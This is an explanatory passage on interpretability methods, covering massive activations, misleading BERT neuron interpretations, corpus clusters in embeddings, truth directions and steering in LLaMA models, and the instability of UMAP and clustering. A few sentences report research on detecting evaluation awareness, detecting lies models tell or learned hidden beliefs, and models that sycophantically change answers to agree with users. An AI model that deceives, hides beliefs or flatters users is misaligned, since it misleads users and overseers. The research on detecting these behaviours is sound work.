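Some activations can be close to almost all the others, like the added point that erased two clusters from a t-SNE plot. The shortest of those outputs had a length of 0.87, and the median length was 5.73. If the vectors are roughly at right angles, two of typical length are about 8.1 apart, but the shortest is about 5.8 from each of them. It would then be the nearest neighbor of nearly every point by Euclidean distance. Ning and colleagues avoided this problem in their UMAP plots by using cosine distance.

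### Experiments that a table doesn't allow

Researchers can test whether position creates the group by running a language model on new texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item first in a text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. This is much stronger evidence that position creates the group than any plot of existing texts.

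The researcher can also check where in the network a group appears and disappears. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the fourth of 64 attention and MLP components and disappear in the 62nd. A plot from the very beginning or end of the network would not show a group caused by them, and the place where the group first appears suggests which component creates it.

Retraining can show whether a group depends on how the model was built. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one choice at a time. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better:

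| Change | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalization of each component's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| Same, but input normalization only for attention's queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function instead of normalization | 153 | 10.0 |

Models that predict text about equally well can thus have very different extreme values, so a PCA plot dominated by these values may reflect the network's design more than language. Few researchers can afford to retrain a model of this size, but changing a single coordinate and running the model again takes far less computation.

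## BERT sentences: clusters that reflect where the text came from

Standardizing activations or dropping their largest coordinates won't reliably remove a cluster that comes from the choice of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into such clusters while trying to find out what single neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, respond to. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, or corpora:

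| Corpus | Sentences | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | 164,246 | Questions from the website Quora |
| QNLI | 58,645 | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set |
| Wikipedia | 203,736 | A random sample of the English edition |
| Toronto BookCorpus | 198,085 | Sentences from online novels |

BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and researchers often use the marker's final-layer activation to represent the whole sentence. The team did the same, which gave them one vector of 768 coordinates per sentence. A UMAP plot of the vectors showed a distinct cluster for each corpus. The team wrote that such coherent clusters gave them "additional confidence in their representational validity".

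They also trained a linear classifier on the full vectors, and it told the corpora apart with high accuracy. There were 813 sentences for every coordinate, too many for the classifier to have succeeded by finding a direction that separates the corpora by chance. The clusters are therefore not a projection artifact, although UMAP may have exaggerated the gaps between them.

Two of the corpora come from Wikipedia and still have their own clusters, so the vectors probably encode something about how the sentences were selected or formatted. An untrained network might also show this split, as one did with handwritten digits.

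### One neuron, three interpretations

Each of the 768 coordinates is the output of one neuron. To interpret a neuron, the team sorted the sentences of a corpus by that neuron's activation and read the top ten. For neuron 221, the top sentences had different subjects in different corpora. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton. In QNLI, the top sentences described dated historical events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

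The team then tested how common such patterns were. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences from one corpus. They knew the corpus, but not whether the sentences were a top ten or a random sample.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
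| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron for a particular concept. Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The samples are small, with five to eight neuron sets per corpus. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another. But it was rare for both annotators to see a pattern in a random sample, so they can't have imagined most of the patterns.

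### Equal activations in different places

One neuron can seem to have several meanings because sentences from different datasets form separate clusters. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, with the Quora questions in a disk of radius 3 around (0, 5) and the Wikipedia sentences in a disk of the same size around (0, −5). If a neuron's activation is the first coordinate, its top Quora questions lie near (3, 5) and its top Wikipedia sentences near (3, −5). Both groups have activations of about 3, but they are about 10 units apart.

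BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of each disk are likely to share a theme. The only connection between the two themes is that each lies at the right-hand edge of its corpus. In the real data, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between two corpora.

Unusual sentences often end up at these edges. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. But neurons still seemed to change meaning between corpora after the team left out the most distant 10%.

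### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster with no such direction. Sentences about mathematics might lie close together even though no direction leads to steadily more mathematics.

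A top-ten list from one corpus can't distinguish these cases, because similar sentences can appear at the top in each. The team found signs that many of the patterns were local. They compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped about two and a half times as much when annotators had found a pattern as when they hadn't.

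They looked for directions by counting words. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. A random ordering would pass this test 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four corpora.

The remaining 1.9% are still good evidence that BERT has some global directions. If the four corpora were unrelated, only one in eight of these combinations would trend the same way in all four, but more than three quarters did. Many involve common words such as "can", "is" and "was".

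### Why more pictures of Quora would not have helped

Suppose the team had studied only Quora. Even if they had plotted the questions with PCA and t-SNE, rerun UMAP with a hundred seeds and standardized the coordinates, the questions about songs would still have been close together and had the highest activations for neuron 221. Setting aside half of the questions as a test set would probably have confirmed the "song title" interpretation as well.

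These checks could all have given the same wrong result, because they all rely on the assumption that Quora questions are representative of English. Ten sentences from a second corpus were enough to refute that assumption. The team first found the UMAP plot of all four corpora reassuring, but it was a reason for caution, since a pattern found in one region may not hold in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several data sets, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes the same recommendation based on their work. Reading two data sets may not show how different they are. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), researchers trained a small language model to tell apart web corpora made with similar filters, such as C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. The model was highly accurate, while people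 did much worse.

A new corpus also changes topic, vocabulary, length and format at once, so it can refute an interpretation without showing which one is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, recommends more controlled changes that preserve the supposed mechanism but remove the shortcuts that could imitate it.

### Source and language in newer text embeddings

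Newer models that turn whole texts into vectors still group them by origin. Fan, Sachan and colleagues tested ten such models in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025). When they clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets, some clusters were mostly bill summaries or mostly tweets. In a PCA plot of Swiss court summaries, the first component separated German from French almost perfectly.

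They then used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify a chosen label while changing the vectors as little as possible. With one model, a search among German and Italian summaries for the same case in the other language ranked the matching summary first 18% of the time before LEACE and 83% after. The vectors already represented what the cases were about, but language had dominated the distances between them.

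Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, asked whether clustering could find the source or language without labels. For Swiss summaries in German, French and Italian, they ran k-means and chose the number of groups with the best silhouette score. Removing the effect of these groups worked as well as removing the effect of the true languages. A researcher who used the same analysis to look for areas of law would have found the three languages instead, and a good silhouette score would have supported mistaking them for areas of law.

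Texts don't always cluster by source, even when a model's vectors encode the source. Kiepura and colleagues also used summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. The k-means clusters of vectors from the model E5-small largely matched the sources, with an agreement of 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the model MiniLM, the agreement was only 0.08, but a linear classifier could identify the source almost perfectly. The same property of the inputs can dominate the distances between vectors in one model and be visible only along a few directions in another.

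Removing a cluster from a plot may not remove the information behind it. After LEACE, Fan and colleagues' German and French summaries overlapped in the PCA plot. But in Kiepura and colleagues' test on the three languages, a small neural network could still identify the language from the corrected vectors. It scored 0.92 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while a linear classifier scored 0.58.

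Similar collections can also overlap from the start. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) clustered vectors of prompts from seven collections and got a silhouette score of only 0.03. Medical and business prompts were fairly concentrated, but three general collections overlapped.

### Changing one property at a time

Recent studies of language models often try to vary one property of the inputs at a time instead of only adding a new corpus. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined linear probes meant to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5%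 of the rewritten requests as tests.

When the training data included both formats for both purposes, this error fell sharply, to 7.2%. But the new probe may be detecting the source of the text rather than testing, because all the user requests, rewritten or not, came from a collection called ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in PCA plots of hidden states from three families of language models. Harmful prompts clustered with harmless rewrites that had the same structure, and prompts from other data sets formed their own clusters. A plot that seems to separate true from false statements could mislead in the same way.

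The closest current parallel to neuron 221 involves sparse autoencoder features. Researchers often have a language model read the texts that activate each feature most and then name the feature, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues read top-ten lists. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested such names in Gemma-3-27B with translations of the same sentences. It used features whose names described content and that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.

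In a late layer, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 30.1% of Serbian translations. They missed more of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script than in Latin script, although the words were the same. The features' names are often partly right, because the features respond to the same meaning in more than one language. But the names don't show where the features stop working.

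A model may still have a global concept when a neuron seems to change meaning between data sets. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts wrong answers. They selected a few neurons separately for each of three question sets, and no neuron was selected for all three. Yet a classifier fitted to any one question set predicted errors in the other two better than chance.

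In 19 of the 22 selections, the chosen neuron's activity closely tracked that of at least one neuron outside the selection, so the method could easily have picked a different neuron with nearly the same information. The three sets of questions may therefore share a direction that involves many neurons, which a comparison of individual neurons would miss.

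## True and false statements: testing a two-group picture on new data

A second corpus was enough to refute the "song title" interpretation of neuron 221. Researchers have run the same kind of test many times on a more ambitious claim, that language models separate true statements from false ones. Much of this work goes back to the PCA plots in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). *The Geometry of Truth* used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These are weak by today's standards, but later teams have run similar tests on newer models.

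### Statements that differ in little except truth

Marks and Tegmark built most of their statement sets from fixed templates:

| Set | Example or content | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." | 1,496 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | 354 |
| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | The same template with "smaller" | 1,980 |
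| Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" | "It is the case both that … and that …" | 1,500 each |
| Three sets from earlier work | Companies, common claims, factual recall | 1,200 to 31,960 |

They also made negated versions of the first two sets by adding "not". In the city set, they sampled the false countries at the same frequencies as the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

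For each statement, the researchers recorded the activation at the final full stop, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and ran PCA on each set of statements separately. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two components. These groups were absent in the earliest layers and appeared quickly in the early-middle ones, although they appeared later for statements joined by "and". In the smallest model, the number comparisons instead grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

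PCA found this split without using the labels, but the choice of statements helped make it visible. Marks and Tegmark used only numbers from 51 to 99, because with a wider range the size of the numbers dominated the top components. When they recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop, they sometimes saw groups such as "statements ending in China". The plots therefore show that something varies a lot in these sets and differs between true and false statements, but they don't show that it is truth or that it would stand out in ordinary text.

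### From number comparisons to Spanish words

To test the groups on new data, Marks and Tegmark needed a direction meant to separate true statements from false ones. Their simplest direction runs from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. They also used logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the groups. Activations in the 13-billion-parameter model have 5,120 coordinates, more than the number of city statements, so some direction would separate those statements however they were labeled. An informative test therefore has to use other statements.

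Directions fitted to the two sets of number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish word statements correctly in both larger models, regardless of the fitting method. This greatly raised confidence in the groups, because statements about numbers and statements about Spanish words have little in common besides being true or false.

In some of the transfer tests, Marks and Tegmark plotted other sets of statements along the first principal component of the city statements. True and false statements separated along this axis too, even in sets from earlier work. These plots are better evidence than another PCA of the city statements would have been, because the new statements had no influence on the axis.

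### Negated statements

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had found that similar classifiers could fail on statements containing "not". They trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements on several topics. These classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time on a new topic, scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

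This test used no pictures, and it lowered confidence more than any other early check. The classifiers had passed a test on a new topic, but they had apparently learned something that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem in their plots. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and lined up in later layers. One possible explanation is that the model has a feature for close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so the feature would be active for both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

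Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies a plane instead of a line. One direction in the plane separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The other, the polarity direction, also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and call their strengths *g* (general) and *p* (polarity). The average activations are then:

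| Statement | General | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | g | p |
| False, affirmative | −g | −p |
| True, negated | g | −p |
| False, negated | −g | p |

A researcher who uses only affirmative statements finds the direction (*g*, *p*). True negated statements score *g*² − *p*² along this direction and false ones score *p*² − *g*², up to a common factor. If *g* is 1 and *p* is 2, the scores are −3 and 3, so the classifier labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If *g* and *p* are equal, both scores are 0 and the classifier does no better than chance. If *g* is 2 and *p* is 1, the scores are 3 and −3, and the classifier labels both correctly. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity direction.

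*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports all three cases in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4 onward, a direction fitted to affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on other affirmative ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it almost always scored false statements above true ones. It worked well on negated statements in the middle layers.

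The strengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who plotted only affirmative statements would have seen two clean groups well before the model had a direction that separated true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

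The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used three layers near the end of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. It tested models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and found that directions transferred well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

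### Text that is merely likely

A model trained to predict text might separate likely statements from unlikely ones without representing truth. Likelihood and truth are hard to tell apart in affirmative statements. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with truth at 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words. The high accuracy on Spanish words alone therefore can't rule out that the model is separating statements by likelihood.

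Negated statements can help distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks probability, because truth and probability are negatively correlated in them (−0.63 and −0.89). For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. A direction that tracks probability should therefore misclassify most of these statements.

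Marks and Tegmark tested this by fitting a direction to 10,000 texts that were neither true nor false, each ending in the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. This direction classified the Spanish words well but did worse than guessing on some of the sets where truth and probability conflict. By contrast, adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on negated Spanish words, so the resulting direction must reflect more than probability.

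The control is limited because Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, for which "true" is almost the same as "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen such properties that could produce the same accuracy. Researchers can't easily separate these properties from truth using statements they can label with confidence.

### Moving an activation to change the answer

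A direction that classifies every statement correctly may still have no effect on the model's output, so Marks and Tegmark changed activations while the model was running.

The researchers first had to find which activations affected the model's answer. They gave the model two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for the third label. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved toward TRUE. Activations at three places had a large effect: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The end of the statement seemed the best place to look for a judgment about the whole statement.

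The main experiment had five steps:

1. Fit a direction to one set of statements, such as the cities.
2. Scale it so that, as measured by the classifier, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one.
3. Give the model two labeled Spanish word statements and a third without a label.
4. While the model processes the third statement, add the direction to the activations at its end if it is false, or subtract it if it is true.
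5. Let the model finish, and compare the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE.

The result is 0 if the answers don't change and 1 if the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, or the reverse. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The result is then (0.5 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79.

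These are the effects for directions that connect the two averages:

| Direction fitted to | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
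| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

So a direction learned from cities could almost completely reverse the model's judgments about Spanish words. This is the strongest evidence that the model uses information along these directions, and more plots could not have provided it.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. The direction for likely text had a substantial effect in three of the four columns, and in the smaller model it changed false to true almost as well as the city direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated for Spanish words. The experiment used only affirmative statements, so it can't show whether the model's answers depended on truth or on probability. The clearest difference is in the last column, where subtracting the likely-text direction had an effect of only 0.27.

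Classification accuracy predicted these effects poorly. Logistic regression on both sets of number comparisons classified the Spanish words about as well as the other methods, but its direction had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression can tilt its direction away from the truth direction to avoid interference from other features. Suppose truth runs along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature varies strongly along (1, 1). The best classifier then uses roughly (1, −1), so the unrelated feature has little effect on its output. But moving an activation along (1, −1) changes truth inefficiently, because a step of length 1 moves it only about 0.71 along the truth direction.

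### The most prominent feature

Researchers would like to find what a model knows without labels, since they can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to do this with pairs of opposite statements. It looks for a direction that gives the two members probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0.

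Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that these conditions don't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, both terms are 0, the lowest possible value, if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The proof shows that such solutions exist but not that the method will find them.

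Farquhar and colleagues gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did CCS in many of its 50 runs. A PCA plot showed two prominent groups, one for each word, with a weaker division by the content of the review.

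When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods also detected her opinion instead of the review's. Levinstein and Herrmann had a similar problem with CCS on plain factual statements. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and in two of the three layers it had learned which statements contained a negation.

These experiments weaken the PCA plots as evidence, but they don't refute the transfer results of Marks and Tegmark, who fitted most of their directions with labels. PCA shows whatever varies most. When statements differ in little except truth, that tends to be truth or something closely correlated with it. A new picture was a useful check here because the prompts had changed.

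### Transfer in newer models

Later work has mostly tested how well a truth direction transfers to other data sets and tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), found that training on more than 40 data sets greatly improved transfer. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) fitted a separate direction for each of several tasks and found that most of them failed on the other tasks, except within groups of similar tasks. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

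*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) showed that low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two directions do different things. Activations barely vary along most of the 8,192 coordinates of Llama-3.3-70B, so two directions can differ greatly along those coordinates and still classify statements alike. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well directions transferred, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98%.

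Ying and colleagues also tested five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Directions fitted to one kind worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

Training on all the data sets together produced a direction that worked on all of them, so a shared direction exists. But because the test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, this result doesn't show that the direction would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds.

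Truth directions also work less well when a statement requires several steps of reasoning. Poulis and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A direction fitted to a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, compared with 0.82 for a direction fitted to the five-city statements.

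Yet in a plot along that second direction, the true and false five-city statements were almost indistinguishable. For two normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.82 means that the averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, close enough that the combined data form a single hump. A reader relying on the plot would have missed a difference that the classifier could partly detect.

The truth direction also depends on context. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement is correct made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that directions transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie but poorly to longer ones. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026),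 compared directions with and without added context in four models and found that the two were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle layers.

Newer interventions complicate the picture of what models use. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found that cones of directions, not just a single direction, can change how a model judges statements. Ying and colleagues moved activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Moving them along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Moving them along the shared direction lowered the relative log-probability by 0.07. These effects are small, and recalling a fact is a different task from labeling a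 statement TRUE or FALSE, so they don't contradict the large effects in LLaMA-2. But a direction that classifies many kinds of statement may be poor for changing what the model does.

Learning such directions may also help models predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so the truth of earlier statements helped to predict the next one. The model first memorized individual facts and only later began to separate true from false statements along a direction.

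Most of these experiments concern statements a model reads, and detecting lies it tells is harder. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors, two of them based on activations, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. The institute also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that it could verify. Both activation-based detectors did much worse on these models, so success on prompted lies is not good evidence that a detector will catch lies a model has learned through training.

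## Repeated UMAP runs on 31 data sets: what more views can show

Testing the truth directions on new statements was a far better check than plotting the old statements again could have been. But new data can be hard to get, while rerunning a projection takes a single command. Because UMAP and t-SNE pictures vary from run to run, a group that appears in every run seems easier to believe.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) measured how much UMAP pictures change from run to run. They used 31 data sets, ranging from 100 points with two coordinates each to 11 million points with 28 coordinates each. Two of the sets consist of word vectors, 5,013 from the language model OLMo 2 and 400,000 from the older GloVe. They kept UMAP's default settings and made 1,000 pictures per data set for most sets, 100 for each of the larger ones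 and 10 for each of the two largest. They released more than a million pictures, including those from runs on altered data.

Two pictures can look different just because one is upside down. The team therefore used Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and resizes one picture to match another as closely as possible, and then measured the remaining difference.

This difference was much larger for some data sets than for others. One artificial set has 200 points in two classes, arranged in circles in three dimensions. The number of apparent clusters and outliers in its pictures changed from run to run, so researchers with identical data and settings could have disagreed about how many groups it contained.

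UMAP pictures of a three-dimensional normal distribution hardly changed over 1,000 runs, yet they all showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have. A researcher who ran UMAP several times would have taken the agreement as confirmation that these areas were real.

A new seed leaves each point's nearest neighbors almost unchanged, so UMAP exaggerates the same chance patterns in the sample on every run, as t-SNE does with its noise clumps.

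### The median picture

For data whose pictures change from run to run, Nylund and colleagues propose aligning all the pictures and placing each point at its median position. In the circles example, the median picture showed the clusters in the original data without anyone having to choose one run. Median pictures did about as well as single runs on most standard quality scores.

The median can show where a point usually lands when the average does not. Suppose a point lands at position 0 in 600 runs and at position 10 in the other 400. The average is 4, where the point never lands, while the median is 0. But the median picture doesn't show that the point landed elsewhere in 400 runs, so the team colors each point by how far it moves between runs. They also tried other displays, including ellipses that cover most of a point's positions, but they have not yet tested which displays help readers.

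A median can't correct an error that all the runs share. For the normal distribution, the median of 1,000 pictures was almost identical to a single picture, including the false dense areas.

### Changing the data between runs

Nylund and colleagues altered the data slightly before each run to expose such stable errors. They added random noise, scaled as a percentage of the data's standard deviation, or left out a random share of the points. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false pattern in the normal distribution and had little effect on the average quality scores. Larger amounts of noise, and subsampling, made the pictures worse at preserving neighbors, so strong perturbation can blur real small groups. These changes generally improved several scores for clusters and overall distances, however. Stress, for example, was usually lowest when each run used 90% of the points.

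Noise of 1% to 5% may be too weak to break up false patterns in activations. Among 3,000 points drawn from a three-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in each dimension, a point near the center is typically about 0.1 from its nearest neighbor. Noise of 5% moves it by about 0.08, which is enough to reshuffle its neighbors. With 4,096 such dimensions, the squared distances between points have a standard deviation of about 180. The same 5% noise adds about 20 to all of them, which doesn't change their order, plus a random amount that varies between pairs and is typically only about 13. Most points would keep most of their nearest neighbors, so a false pattern that depends on those neighbors would probably survive.

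Subsampling has a similar weakness. If each run uses a random 90% of the points, any two runs share about 90% of their points. If 50 points formed an accidental clump, about 45 of them would still appear in each run.

Liu and colleagues, whose work on sudden jumps in t-SNE came up earlier, calculate where a single point would land in the picture if its original coordinates changed and all the other points stayed fixed. In one demonstration, they took 500 points from two overlapping normal distributions and moved an extra point in a straight line from the center of one distribution to the center of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the point jumped across an empty gap in the picture from one cluster to the other, although the distributions overlapped continuously in the original data.

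Their *perturbation score* measures how far a point moves in the picture after a moderate change to its input. They tested it on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which t-SNE had cut into two pieces. The score was high along the cut. Two other diagnostic programs, scDEED and EMBEDR, rated most of the points as unreliable and so didn't reveal where the cut was.

The score can also help find points that don't belong in a cluster. The team ran t-SNE on an image classifier's features for CIFAR10 photographs and for pictures of textures, which the classifier had never learned to recognize. Some textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. The perturbation score distinguished them from the real members with an average AUROC of 0.75. This is too low to rely on for individual points, but rerunning t-SNE with new seeds would not have been an equivalent test,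 because a point can land in the wrong cluster every time.

*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, by Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, covers three kinds of change to the data: resampling the points, duplicating outliers and adding noise. For each kind and strength of change, the team made ten altered data sets and ran t-SNE and UMAP with five seeds on each. They used scores such as trustworthiness and continuity to compare each picture with the altered data it was made from, not with the other pictures. A picture that changes because the data changed may still be accurate.

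One of their data sets contains 6,188 cells from developing roundworms. A PCA plot showed several paths along which different types of nerve cell develop. After the team duplicated outliers equal to 1% of the data, only one path remained clear. PCA involves no chance, so rerunning it on the original data would have produced the same plot every time and would not have revealed this sensitivity to outliers.

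The paths correspond to known types of nerve cell, so their disappearance didn't mean they were false. With multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve all distances, duplicating outliers made the paths easier to see. The team suggests that the extra copies gave more weight to rare cells, which would otherwise have had little effect on the picture. A pattern that vanishes under perturbation needs another check, but it may still be real.

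### Stable clusters in data without gaps

Clustering researchers met the same problem long before UMAP. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a popular way to choose the number of clusters, which is to pick the number that gives the most stable results. The reasoning is that an algorithm that has to split a real cluster or merge two will do so differently on each new sample.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that this reasoning fails for large samples. Algorithms such as k-means look for the grouping that minimizes some quantity, which for k-means is the average squared distance from a point to the center of its group. If only one grouping minimizes that quantity, an algorithm that finds it will return nearly the same grouping for every large sample, whether or not the data have gaps.

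Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 are the simplest example. K-means cuts the line into *k* equal pieces. The cuts fall in nearly the same places every time, so the result is stable for every *k* even though the data have no clusters.

Another example has two real clusters, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. If k-means is set to find three groups, it has to split one of them. When the clusters are equally large, splitting either one gives the same squared error, so the result changes from sample to sample. This instability is a correct sign that three is the wrong number. But if the second cluster has slightly more points, splitting it always gives a lower error. The wrong answer is then stable because of a small imbalance that has nothing to do with the number of clusters.

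Real data are rarely perfectly balanced, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters. Their proof applies to clustering algorithms as the sample size grows without limit. With a few hundred points, the result can still alternate between two groupings that score almost equally well on the algorithm's objective, so instability remains a useful warning.

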